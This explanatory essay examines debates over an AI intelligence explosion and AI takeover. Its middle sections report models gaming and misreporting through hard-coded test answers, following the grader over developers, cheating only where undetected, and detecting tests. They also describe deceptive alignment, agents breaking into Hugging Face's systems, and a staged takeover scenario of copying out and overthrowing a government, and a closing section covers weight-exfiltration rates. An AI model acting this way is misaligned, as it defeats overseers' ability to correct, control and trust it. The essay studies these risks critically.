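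The November report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates how often OpenAI's agents finish real research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

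OpenAI's researchers use these agents heavily. Efosa Udinmwen reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) that the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices and the heaviest users reached $23,000. The company still describes people as central to AI development.

METR followed on 20 November with a report on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It measures time horizons, meaning how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued for another year, it would grow about tenfold, to nearly seven working weeks.

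These two sets of results seem to conflict. An agent that completes 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours has a time horizon of at most a few hours, well short of 27. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) bases his argument against forecasts of imminent superintelligence largely on this gap. He compares estimates of the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. Those based on METR's benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted.

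Naam is right that a company's own research tasks are a better guide than benchmarks to how soon it could automate its research, because they depend on unwritten knowledge and often have no clear test of success. But OpenAI's measure is stricter in one way, because it counts only tasks that the agent finishes without human intervention. An agent that needs one correction may still save its user most of an afternoon. In seven months, OpenAI's success rates doubled on the shorter tasks and nearly tripled on the longer ones. Full automation therefore seems to be further off than one would expect from benchmarks, but approaching quickly.

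### Why revenue growth is slowing

Near the end of the interview, Patel asked why revenue growth is slowing if AI progress has doubled. If it has, he reasoned, AI should be getting more useful faster, and customers should be paying for it.

The slowdown follows rapid growth. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing fast enough to multiply by eight in a year. In a later article, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Todd put OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue at $100 billion by July. Expert forecasters had expected $90 billion by the end of the year.

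Growth like that can't last long without changing the whole economy. Growing tenfold a year for two more years would turn $100 billion into $10 trillion, close to a tenth of what the world produces in a year. Growth would probably slow somewhat unless AI were about to take over a large part of all paid work.

The mix of companies also affects overall growth. Todd found that OpenAI had been growing by a factor of three to four a year and Anthropic by about ten. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, overall growth rose toward Anthropic's rate, even though neither company had sped up. Once Anthropic makes up most of the total, any slowdown there will reduce overall growth by almost as much.

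Limited chip supply and low prices may also hold down revenue. Companies can't sell answers they lack the chips to produce, and chips running experiments aren't available to serve customers. Todd adds that fierce competition from open-source models can push prices below the value customers get. In either case, AI could become much more useful without revenue keeping up.

METR's estimate also depends partly on models that Anthropic hadn't released. Customers pay only for released models, so revenue reflects the recent acceleration late, if at all.

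The explanation least favorable to Christiano is that AI has improved mainly at well-specified tasks, which are a small part of most jobs. A model could get much better at benchmark problems without an accountant or a lawyer noticing much difference. The slowdown in revenue is some evidence for this explanation, and against the idea that AI is about to replace most workers. It is much weaker evidence against the feedback loop, which needs AIs to be good at AI research, not accounting.

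### Objections from Patel's audience

Patel addressed that gap between AI research and other work in his follow-up video. In it, his general manager, Max Farrens, read him the audience's objections to Patel's own forecast of superintelligence. Christiano may not agree with all of Patel's replies.

A reader named Jim asked whether Patel had a real job in which he used AI all day, because Jim did and saw nothing like the progress Patel described. Patel mostly agreed with him. He said that AIs are currently worse than people at almost everything, and that anyone who thinks GPT-6 could automate all office work is wrong. But he argued that AIs don't have to be good at most jobs first, because if they become good at AI research, they can build more general systems that are good at those jobs. He expects such AIs to make as much progress in one year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6, perhaps starting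 from a model like GPT-7 or GPT-8.

This is a good answer to Jim, since an AI can be a poor office worker and a good machine-learning researcher. But it depends heavily on AI research being the kind of work that AIs can learn to do well.

Cindy Wu, writing on X, doubted that. An AI can quickly improve a score once someone has defined it, but choosing a good score is most of the difficulty. Researchers have to turn a vague idea such as "general intelligence" into something measurable that a model can't game, and then they need data and practice tasks for it. Wu thought Patel had skipped the hard part by assuming that AI would automate the data too.

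Patel replied that AI research already has good measures. In pre-training, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and researchers can check how well it predicts text it has never seen. He suggested other measures that would work for any kind of AI: how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematical problems it solves, or how quickly it could work out general relativity if trained only on texts from before 1700. He also argued that improvements made for one purpose tend to help with others. Researchers invented the Transformer to translate languages, and it also turned out to be good at generating text and images.

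That history is the stronger half of his reply. Some of the measures he proposes would be slow and expensive to use. Testing an AI that knows nothing from after 1700 means training a new one from scratch for every serious attempt, so the shortage of chips would again be a constraint.

Patel had paid for an experiment to test whether data or model design had done more to improve pre-training. He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Data explained more of the progress, but most of the improvement in data came from better ways of filtering text and generating artificial text. Machine-learning researchers do this work without being experts in anything else, so Patel thinks an AI with the same skills could do it too.

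The experiment answers Wu's objection about pre-training, at least as far as public data can show. It doesn't cover the practice tasks companies use to train agents by reinforcement learning, which Wu's objection also included. Gaming is a particular problem in those tasks because reinforcement learning strengthens cheating as readily as real improvement.

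## Why would AIs try to take power, and how could they overthrow a government?

In Christiano's explanation, the reward-driven training he described in his September statement could be enough to make AIs try to take power, even if nobody builds an AI that hates people or craves power. He explained how this could end in a struggle for control in an earlier talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*. People decide the scores, so AIs that together removed people from power could get high scores that nobody would be able to correct.

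When researchers write that a model "seeks" reward, they mean that its behavior depends on what it has learned about how graders give scores, whether or not it has feelings about reward. The argument that this could lead to a takeover has several steps, and researchers have observed only the earlier ones.

### From high scores to cheating

Suppose a programmer asks a model for a program that converts dates from one format to another, and the grader tests it on ten dates. The model writes a program that contains the ten expected answers and can't convert any other date. The program gets full marks, so training makes this behavior more likely. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the task was meant to achieve. Greenblatt told Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 Anthropic model, used to write test answers into its programs this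 way.

Patel used to find such cheating fairly unthreatening because he thought training strengthened only the particular tricks a model had already used, and no training task involves taking over the world. Greenblatt agreed that Sonnet's cheating was narrow, but said some later models have learned a general tendency to seek high scores. He guessed that most incidents, if examined closely, would still resemble something in training.

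### From cheating to following the grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, tested for that general tendency in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They needed a way to distinguish a model that follows the grader from one that follows its developers, since the two behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

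They did this by giving models false beliefs that set the two against each other. They generated thousands of documents, including memos, news articles and academic papers, about a world in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They trained one copy of a model on these documents, and a second copy on documents in which the grader rewards honesty and the leadership prefers finishing the task. They then put both copies in the same situation, where the model has to break a promise to a supervisor to complete its task.

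A model that follows its developers should break the promise more often in the second copy, where the leadership wants the task finished, while one that follows the grader should break it more often in the first. The researchers tested an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model from the same training run.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty | Difference |
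|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version followed the grader far more closely, sometimes while acknowledging in its written reasoning that its developers wanted something else. Højmark and colleagues found the same trend, on average, with trivial coding style choices such as single or double quotation marks, although its strength varied between sets of tasks. Training another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift toward the grader's supposed preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

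The researchers tested the method on models they had trained to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it always identified correctly whom the model had been trained to please.

The results have important limits. The o3 versions had no safety training, so a finished product might behave better. The tests mainly covered programming, and the researchers don't claim the results hold elsewhere. Both copies of the early version also broke their promises much less often than the unaltered model, probably because the documents drew attention to honesty. But the experiment is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to put the grader ahead of its developers, and that this tendency can grow as training continues.

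### From following the grader to controlling it

The next step is mostly inference. In his talk, Christiano described a range of behavior, from flattering the person who gives the score, to interfering with the evidence that person relies on, to disempowering people altogether so that nobody can go back and lower the score. Højmark and colleagues say only that an AI might try to seize the reward process "in the limit", and their experiment didn't test for it.

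The precedent people usually cite is from July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). According to *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026), Cotra wrote that, compared with the reward hacks of six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full takeover. Her figure describes how far the behavior had moved in those six months, not a probability.

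Patel asked Greenblatt why an AI that wanted a high score would bother taking over the world. An agent told to design the next iPhone could break into OpenAI's servers, give itself full marks and stop there. Greenblatt replied that companies would respond by securing those servers and training models not to attack them. That could leave models that plan further ahead, or that really want to make the iPhone and would take over the world to make a better one. He also thought that if taking over became easy enough, an AI might do it just to keep its options open.

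This reply explains how the motive could arise in a system much more capable than today's. But it assumes that preventing the easy cheats would not also prevent the more ambitious ones, and nobody has yet shown this.

Deceptive alignment is a second route to the same behavior. A model might pick up some other goal during training, such as its own survival, and then behave well so that further training doesn't change that goal. It would pursue high scores as long as people could modify it, and might stop once they couldn't. Højmark and colleagues' method can't distinguish such a model from one that pursues reward for its own sake. Christiano considered both routes plausible, but he called his conclusions somewhat speculative and put the chance of such outcomes in the tens of percent, well short of very likely.

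### What a model learns from being caught

During training, developers can give a model a low score whenever they catch it cheating. Christiano said this could teach the model either not to cheat or to make sure nobody finds out. He thought it was very unclear which it would learn.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the second is possible. Suppose that honest work earns an average score of 0.6, a cheat that the grader misses earns 1, and a cheat that the grader catches earns 0. The grader catches every cheat on 90% of tasks and none on the other 10%. A model that always cheats averages only 0.1, so training quickly discourages it. A model that cheats only on tasks where the grader would miss it averages 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.64, so training slightly favors it over an honest model, which averages 0.6.

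A model that cheats selectively has this advantage only if it can tell the two kinds of task apart. Training might still produce an honest model, because honesty is a simpler rule and scores almost as well. But the 10% would probably grow as AIs took on work that people understand less well, and so would the reward for selective cheating.

Patel compared the problem to raising children. Parents punish the bad behavior they discover, and most children grow up with decent values instead of waiting to misbehave until their parents are too old to stop them. Greenblatt answered that evolution gave children social instincts, and that AIs go through far more training in which cheating can be rewarded. Patel pointed out that developers also have far more ways to shape an AI, since they can put millions of copies through staged temptations and adjust the model directly. Greenblatt accepted this but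 said AIs are still more likely than his human colleagues to pretend they have finished a job.

Patel also cited Anthropic's audits, which have generally found less misbehavior in newer models even though reinforcement learning has become a much larger part of training. Greenblatt suspects that the models usually detect that they are being tested. Patel then asked how anyone could disprove a theory in which the danger increases as the results improve.

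This was a fair challenge, and Greenblatt partly conceded it. He said that better results are still evidence of improvement, and that worse ones would worry him more. He had also made the falsifiable prediction that cheating would become rarer while the worst cases became more serious. He thinks events have roughly matched it, except that some misbehavior recently became more common again, which he had not expected.

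### Does "rogue" humanize software?

Moody objects to these warnings describing AI agents as "going rogue". He says the phrase unhelpfully attributes human qualities to software, and that it makes good headlines but is likely to obscure important issues. It suggests a loyal employee who turned against the company, but the agents did what their training had made likely, and people chose the training tasks, the grader and how much access the agents had.

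That is a good reason to avoid the word, but it doesn't refute Christiano's argument. Højmark and colleagues measured how a model's actions changed when its beliefs about the grader changed, and their result would be the same even if the model had no inner life. A chess program can take its opponent's queen without hating the opponent. Similarly, software that reliably selects high-scoring actions could resist correction if that raised its score.

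After using human terms to describe how agents pressed one another to make sacrifices for the group, Moody himself conceded that it was hard to see what other words would fit.

### What today's models reveal about later ones

Most people who use AI models find them polite and helpful, and the models usually do as they are asked. Patel reports that Kokotajlo and Erdil disagreed about how well future AIs, vastly more numerous and capable than people, would treat humanity, and about whether the good behavior of current models is relevant to that. Kokotajlo, the more pessimistic of the two about takeover, doesn't find today's models very reassuring.

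Christiano argued in the interview that a model's good behavior is weak evidence of its goals when it has reasons to behave well regardless of what they are. As long as a takeover is impossible, he said, every model behaves well, because people would step in and correct any model that tried to seize control. If so, a model could behave well for years and then act very differently once the balance of power had changed.

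The evidence still has some value, though, because today's models aren't skillful enough to hide every bad tendency, and some of them cheat openly. If a model had thousands of chances to cheat, with no sign that anyone would check, and behaved well each time, that would count in its favor. Greenblatt thinks tasks at the limit of a model's ability are the most informative, because he sees the most cheating there. On easy tasks, doing the work properly is usually the best way to get a high score.

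The disagreement is therefore partly about whether training makes models considerate or only rewards them for acting considerately. The o3 experiment supports the second answer for one model without safety training, but it can't settle the question for later models that have had a lot of it.

### How the takeover would unfold

According to Häggström, the scenario Christiano described to Patel begins when a large group of AI agents inside an AI company gains effective control of the company and copies itself to outside computers. Billions of copies, each more capable than a person, then take control of infrastructure that depends on the internet, and finally overthrow the US government. Häggström compares this to the Hugging Face incident on a vastly larger scale, and reports that Christiano thinks all of it could plausibly happen within six to twelve months unless people act quickly to prevent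 it.

The first stage becomes easier as a company hands over more of its work to AIs. If AIs write the code, run the experiments and check one another's results, the staff may be formally in charge without knowing what is going on. Greenblatt adds that AIs responsible for training the next model could give it goals that suit them. Only those AIs would have to take part, and the next model would carry those goals into everything it did. Mowshowitz quotes Christiano as saying that companies' risk assessment and governance are probably too immature to detect when things start to go wrong.

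A copied model is only a file until it runs on chips, so running billions of copies would require an enormous amount of computing power or much more efficient software. Christiano's scenario begins with AIs taking over a leading AI company, which would give them a large supply of chips from the start, an advantage that a single agent loose on the internet would lack.

AIs that controlled the internet would have power over much of what a modern government needs to act. Officials use the internet to pay employees, communicate with one another and find out what is happening in the country. A government that lost these abilities could become powerless even if its buildings and army remained intact.

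The AI that Christiano described in Toronto could also recruit human allies or "play off humans with conflicting goals", according to Gibbs. If the government took drastic action to shut the AI down, ordinary people might not know whether AI had caused the problem or whether the government or technology companies were abusing AI.

Human allies make the scenario considerably more plausible. The AIs wouldn't have to defeat a united population, because part of the public might see the government's response as the real threat and resist it. Allies could also do physical work that software can't.

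### Why many AIs would act together

One misbehaving AI poses little danger when many other AIs would report or oppose it. A takeover requires a great many AIs to act together, and Patel found this the hardest part of Greenblatt's case to accept. He could believe that thousands of agents trained to work as a team might cheat together, but he didn't see why billions of AIs, including models from competing companies, would join what he called a "global communist uprising".

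Christiano answered a similar question in his talk by comparing an AI takeover to a human revolt or coup. If each AI expects the others to stay loyal, rebelling is pointless because the others would crush the rebellion. If each expects the others to rebel, that deterrent disappears. Both situations are self-sustaining, but the world could move from the first to the second quite suddenly. This might happen if a war weakened human control, or if a few AIs misbehaved and convinced others that humans were already losing control. The easier a takeover would be, the fewer AIs it would take to start this shift.

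This explanation requires many AIs to have the same hidden tendency. Greenblatt thinks they might, because companies train each new model partly on data from the previous one. He gave the example of Google's Gemini models, which were prone to despair and constantly called themselves failures. Google's researchers removed every example that looked like despair from the data for one stage of training, but models trained on the remaining data still showed it. Evidently, a trait can pass from one generation to the next even when nobody intends it or can find it in the data.

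That example shows how models from one company could share a flaw, but it is much weaker evidence about models from different companies. Patel's objection is weaker against the scenario Christiano gave him, because most of the copies would come from one company and share whatever flaw started the takeover, though rival companies' AIs might still side with the government.

### The weakest stage

Even a well-coordinated group of AIs would have to overcome the armed forces. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026), Jake Steckler, a former company commander in the US military, argues that most takeover stories fail at this step. He takes the recent incidents seriously, but thinks that going from controlling computers to controlling physical force is far harder than AI safety researchers assume.

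Steckler considers three ways an AI could overthrow a government: seizing the military's existing weapons, building its own, or persuading or threatening leaders into ordering their forces to stand down. Seizing weapons would be hard because American military equipment is generally under guard, operated by people and disconnected from the internet. Steckler was once responsible for about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, drones, vehicles and other equipment. He writes that AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. Military drones still need people to launch them.

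The armed forces could give AI more control over their weapons, but they change slowly. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, 30 years after machine guns made mounted cavalry obsolete. The Defense Department used eight-inch floppy disks, a 1970s technology, in its nuclear command system until 2019.

Steckler also argues that even if each obstacle can be overcome, the chance of overcoming all of them is small. If a scenario has four stages and each has a 50% chance once the previous one has happened, the whole scenario has only about a 6% chance. At 75% for each stage, it rises to about 32%. The result depends heavily on how much success at one stage improves the odds at the next. An AI clever enough to take control of its developer would probably be better than average at the remaining stages too.

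Steckler's evidence about equipment is convincing, but it applies mainly to the first of his three routes. Helicopters that no AI can disable wouldn't help a government much if its commanders didn't know which orders were genuine, or if its citizens were fighting over who was to blame. Christiano's point about allies and confusion fits the third route best. It doesn't settle whether AIs would have the physical and practical skill for the other two.

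Patel also objected, in talking to Greenblatt, that smaller disasters would probably kill people or cost billions of dollars long before AIs could take over, and he hoped these would frighten society into stopping AI development. Greenblatt thought such warnings were plausible, but he also thought that competition between the United States and China might keep development going, or that companies might fix the visible problem without fixing its cause. An intelligence explosion would also leave less time for warnings to appear and governments to respond.

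The last stage of a takeover is the least plausible over the next year because the US military will not hand control of its weapons to AI in 12 months, and AIs could not reliably make up for that with allies or confusion. AIs that got as far as running the internet could still do terrible harm without gaining lasting control of the country.

The military obstacle could shrink over time, and AIs' uncertain motives would then matter more. In his earlier talk, Christiano said the most likely takeover would happen in a world where AIs already ran factories, wrote most code and would fight any war. He thought AIs acting together could take over in that world even if things went well, so people's safety would depend on the AIs not wanting to.

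## Could an AI trained inside a data center cope with the real world?

AI companies train models largely on tasks that a computer can set and grade, such as programming exercises and math problems. An AI with a great deal of this training might excel at these tasks but still be poor at politics, business or war, for which nobody can build realistic exercises. It would then lack skills it would probably need to take over, such as winning human allies.

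According to Patel's summary of the interview, Christiano argued that even a system trained entirely inside a data center could have a mix of abilities that left people very little chance of competing with or controlling it. Patel titled one of the two chapters on this question "Superintelligence will be good at learning from real-world experience". If that is right, an AI wouldn't need every skill before it left the data center, because it could learn the rest outside.

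### The sim-to-real gap

Roboticists have worked on a version of this problem for years. A simulated robot can practice thousands of times faster than a real one, without breaking anything when it falls. But a simulation always differs from the world, so the robot usually performs worse in a real body, a loss roboticists call the sim-to-real gap. *World Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that predict how their surroundings will change, divides the gap into two parts. Things look different because of lighting, textures and cameras, and they move differently because simulators simplify friction, soft materials and motor delays.

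The size of the gap between simulation and reality depends on the task. *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* (Lee, 2026) describes how the robotics company Figure taught a robot to walk in simulation. The real robot then walked without any adjustments. Hammering a nail is much harder to teach this way because a hammer, unlike a floor, shifts as the robot uses it. A small error in the simulated friction can leave the robot with a grip that fails in reality. Ropes and half-full wine glasses are even harder to simulate, and people are the hardest.

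### A robot hand that practiced only in simulation

One remedy is to vary the simulation so widely that the real world resembles just another variation. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with a five-fingered robot hand, which had to turn a block in its palm to a target orientation. They used reinforcement learning, with a reward for each movement that brought the block closer to the target. Reaching the target earned 5 extra points, and dropping the block lost 20.

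A group of 384 machines generated about two years of simulated practice every hour. The physics changed with each attempt. The masses of the block and the parts of the hand ranged from 50% to 150% of normal, and surface friction ranged from 70% to 130%. Gravity also varied slightly. The researchers added delays and small random pushes to stand in for effects that the simulator left out.

The trained network had never handled a real block, but it could turn one with the physical hand. It did so even though the simulator was wrong in ways the researchers knew about. For instance, tendons move the real hand, while the simulator applied force directly to the joints.

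The network also had a memory. Because the physics stayed the same throughout each attempt, it could use the first few movements to detect how heavy the block was or how fast a finger moved, and then adjust without any change to its weights. It had learned in simulation how to adapt to a world it had never encountered, which is a small example of what Christiano's conclusion requires.

The example has limits, though. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that acts through machines, notes that a system trained this way can adapt only to the properties its designers chose to vary. Andrychowicz and colleagues also made the task easier to transfer by ignoring the hand's touch sensors, which would have been hard to simulate, and tracking the fingertips with special cameras mounted in a cage around the hand.

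Eight years later, the gap is narrower but still there. *World Models* calls it one of the biggest practical obstacles in its field. *Physical AI* describes an experiment in which combining simulated practice with real demonstrations raised the average success rate on six real tasks from 45% to 83%. That improvement still depended on data from outside the simulator. Lee and many robotics experts doubt that general-purpose robots will be ready for widespread use in the next few years.

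### Why politics is harder to simulate than code

Lee thinks that only some of the work done entirely on a computer avoids this problem. Programming and mathematics follow exact rules that are the same in training as in a real job, and AIs have improved fastest in these fields. But almost every office profession involves dealing with others, and nobody knows how to simulate people well enough.

Developers can still use the roboticists' method of varying the training conditions. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) does this for language models that use software tools, training them with garbled text, failed connections and irrelevant tools. This prepares an agent for unreliable software, but it is much less clear what a developer should vary to prepare one for dealing with a hostile senator.

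Reed (2026) gives the fullest version of the objection in *The Goodhart Singularity*. Reed argues that AIs become good at what they practice, and that for most work the practice material doesn't exist. The internet is full of writing about how to run a company, but it contains no step-by-step record of anyone doing it. Learning from such writing is like learning chess from commentary without seeing the games. Reed says that even a huge gain in learning efficiency wouldn't help if there are no data to learn from.

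AIs could try to invent their own practice tasks, but Reed doubts they could tell whether the tasks were any good. Automatic graders are unreliable even in programming. Reed reports that on SWE-bench, a test in which AIs fix problems in real software, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the fixes that AI graders accept. Some necessary information also doesn't exist until people act. For example, nobody knows exactly what customers will pay for a new product until somebody offers it to them, so no simulator can contain the answer.

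Patel raised a similar objection with Greenblatt on the Dwarkesh Podcast, asking whether an AI could arrive in the Texas politics of the 1940s and outmaneuver Lyndon Johnson. Greenblatt expects AIs that train on a wide variety of strange objectives to do reasonably well in unfamiliar settings. He said it was hard to think of any kind of mental work at which AIs weren't improving. Developers could also test a model in the real world for a few days and take success there as a sign that it would cope with longer tasks.

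Greenblatt added that AIs might not need political skill. If they were extremely good at designing chips, factories and robots, they could transform the world without it. Patel compared this to someone arriving in the 18th century with steamships and machine guns, whose skill at handling Parliament wouldn't matter much.

This argument is good for the next few decades but weaker for the next 12 months. Factories take time to build, and until AIs had robots, they would need people to do the building. In a takeover within a year, persuading people would matter more than designing better machines.

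Reed's objection also has a weakness, because it mainly concerns an AI that stays isolated. AI companies already sell their models to customers, whose work provides some of the missing experience. Reed accepts this, but expects it to be slow, because customers have to adopt the models and agree to share their data. AIs that had escaped their developer's control wouldn't need anyone's agreement. But they would still have to learn from their mistakes, and early ones could alert people while there was time to respond.

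### Having a skill and learning one

A new employee who knows nothing about a company can become more useful than an expert who never improves. Today's models are more like the expert, because training gives them many skills but their weights normally stay fixed once they are in use. A model can use corrections during a conversation, but it loses what it learned when the session ends unless someone has written it down.

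Patel argued in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025) that models' inability to learn from experience was a huge bottleneck. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human work.) He compared using a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes. However good the notes became, nobody would learn to play. He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get models to help produce his podcast, and rated them five out of ten on simple language tasks. He thought that if AI progress stopped, existing models would eliminate less than a quarter of office employment. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any office job as easily as a person does.

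Six months later, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) described a dinner with a biologist who had to decide whether dots on her slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher at the table said it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel argued in the essay that a company can't build a separate training program for every small task in every laboratory, and that people are valuable because they don't need one.

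In the same essay he found it "super implausible" that an automated researcher would work out how to learn like a human while lacking a child's basic learning abilities. He expected human-level learning on the job to be another five to ten years away.

By November 2026, Patel had largely accepted the idea he had called implausible, and expected superintelligence by 2030. He changed his mind because he no longer thought models had to be good learners, not because he had decided they now were. AIs had solved a Millennium Prize problem even though, as Patel granted, there was little sign that they could ask deep questions or open up new fields. He argued that AI research needs those abilities even less than mathematics does, because companies care mainly about whether a training method works. A system that isn't a good learner might therefore try thousands of methods and find one that produces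 a good learner.

That is possible, but the mathematical results don't show that it will happen. Reed points out that researchers can't tell which learning method is best without testing the methods on a varied set of real problems. An AI inside a data center could quickly check whether a method helps with unfamiliar video games, but not whether it helps with running a business.

### How well models learn from experience

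Several researchers who build these systems agree that they learn inefficiently. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning they are worse at applying what they have learned to new situations. In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, an OpenAI researcher who works on training models with less data writes that models still need an extraordinary amount of data to become competent. The researcher adds that models may do so well on benchmarks partly because people can't simulate the new and hostile situations of the real world.

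The same researcher no longer thinks these weaknesses limit the danger much. A model that learns slowly can still gain the power to shape events if its developers keep finding ways to improve it. This is close to Christiano's conclusion, and it comes from someone who takes the critics' evidence seriously.

In September 2026, three other researchers discussed attempts to keep models learning after release (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*). *我们距离RSI还有多远* ("How far are we from RSI?"), by 张, summarizes their main findings. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, said that a model trained to imitate examples starts to lose its older, general abilities after hundreds of small updates. Reinforcement learning preserves those abilities better because it changes the weights less, but for the same reason it adds little new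 knowledge.

According to O'Neill, Cursor, which makes programming tools, already tests its model every five hours and releases the new version if it has improved. 张 said the panel expected the usual interval between new models to shrink from three months to a week, then a day and finally an hour, at which point they would consider the problem solved. Cursor's method is a step in that direction, but it improves one model only at programming, the field where success is easiest to check.

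AIs could partly make up for slow learning by running many copies at once. Suppose, for illustration, that a person needs 1,000 hours to learn a job and an AI needs 100 times as much experience. Ten thousand copies working together could collect those 100,000 hours in ten hours. In his June 2025 essay, Patel wrote that an AI able to combine what all its copies had learned might quickly become a superintelligence in practice, without better algorithms.

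The forgetting O'Neill described is a serious obstacle to combining lessons this way. Extra copies also help less when their experiences are alike, and hardly at all when the events are rare. Ten thousand copies can answer ten thousand customers in an afternoon, but they can learn from only one US presidential election every four years.

The evidence therefore favors Reed on today's models, which learn too slowly and forget too much to master politics or war after leaving a data center. It is less damaging to Christiano's claim about superintelligence, because an AI that was better than people at almost everything would presumably also be better at learning, and could make up for missing practice as talented people do. The objection is stronger against his forecast of a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, which is too high if training inside a data center can't produce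 such a learner.

### What would settle it

According to Patel, Erdil predicts that by 2027 AIs will be able to beat any video game sold on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Both sides could claim these as successes, so how the AIs learned will matter. A model that masters an unfamiliar game in about as many hours as a person needs would support Christiano, while one that first needs the equivalent of several lifetimes of training on that game would support Reed. A laundry robot that practiced only in simulation would be much better evidence for Christiano than one that learned from demonstrations in thousands of homes.

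Office work offers a more direct test. A company could give a model a job it has never practiced, such as negotiating with suppliers, and compare its results in the first week with those in the sixth month. If the model improved steadily without losing older skills, that would answer most of Patel's 2025 objection. Reed's view would gain support if models kept improving on benchmarks but got better at each new kind of work only after companies had collected real data from it.

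In September, Beren Millidge, the chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, was asked for the most likely reason that there might be no explosion of superintelligence by 2036. According to 张, he said that AIs might excel on every benchmark but never cross the sim-to-real gap.

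## Why does weak security at AI companies make rapid progress more dangerous?

Christiano told Patel that weak security was part of why slowing down in the middle of an intelligence explosion would be "very costly and painful". If a company built a very powerful AI and held it back for safety reasons, he saw a good chance that the AI, or the techniques for building it, would leak or be stolen.

The argument starts with a company that discovers better training methods and uses them to build stronger models. Because its security is weak, a rival such as China steals the models or the methods and is soon almost as far along. Later, the company sees signs that it is losing control of its models. It would like to stop and fix them, but the rival would carry on and overtake it, so the company keeps going.

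Constantin reports that Christiano also considers it bad for US national security to keep improving training methods under current security. If China can steal each advance soon after an American company makes it, faster progress strengthens both countries and doesn't increase America's lead. That would weaken the common argument that America should develop AI quickly to stay ahead of China.

The last step of the argument assumes that the rival would carry on. A Chinese company that had stolen a dangerous model would have the same reasons to fear it as the American company, and might stop as well. But it might not have seen the warning signs, or might think it could handle them better, so the American company couldn't be sure that it would stop.

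### How theft uses up a lead

Suppose an American company's closest rival would need nine months to build what the company has now. If the company finds a serious problem, it can pause development for nine months, put all its researchers to work on safety, and still be level with its rival at the end. Theft would let the rival catch up sooner, leaving the company less time for that work.

| What the rival steals | Time until the rival catches up |
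|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 months |
| The training methods, which it uses to train its own model in four months | 4 months |
| The weights of the finished model | A few days |

Fast progress increases what a thief can gain. Suppose AI has made the leading company's research twice as fast as its rival's. In nine months, the company makes progress that would take the rival 18 months, and a thief could copy the result in days. An intelligence explosion would give the company more and more time to spend on safety if nobody stole its work, but theft might leave it with almost none.

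A rival that steals an ordinary chatbot still needs its own researchers to work out how to improve it. A stolen model that can do AI research could do that work too, so the rival wouldn't need to steal every later version to keep up.

The company may not know whether it still has a lead, because a careful thief could copy its files without leaving a trace. Before stopping for nine months, managers would want good reason to believe that nobody had copied their work. Weak security therefore discourages a pause even if nothing has been stolen.

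### Weights and research ideas

Model weights are large files, which makes them harder to steal. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up two terabytes, which would take about 44 hours to send at 100 megabits per second. If the company limits outgoing traffic from the computers that hold the weights to one megabit per second, the transfer would take about six months. Few employees need a copy of the weights, so a company can restrict access to them without slowing its researchers much.

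A research idea may fit on one page, and a person can memorize it. Ideas also have to circulate among hundreds of researchers to be useful, and increasingly among the AI agents that run experiments. Researchers change jobs, publish papers and talk to friends at other companies. Christiano said algorithmic improvements can be "very loosely diffused even normally", before anyone tries to steal them. Ideas can also leak through conventional spying. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that in October authorities arrested a Saudi man accused of bugging a conference room used by OpenAI's executives.

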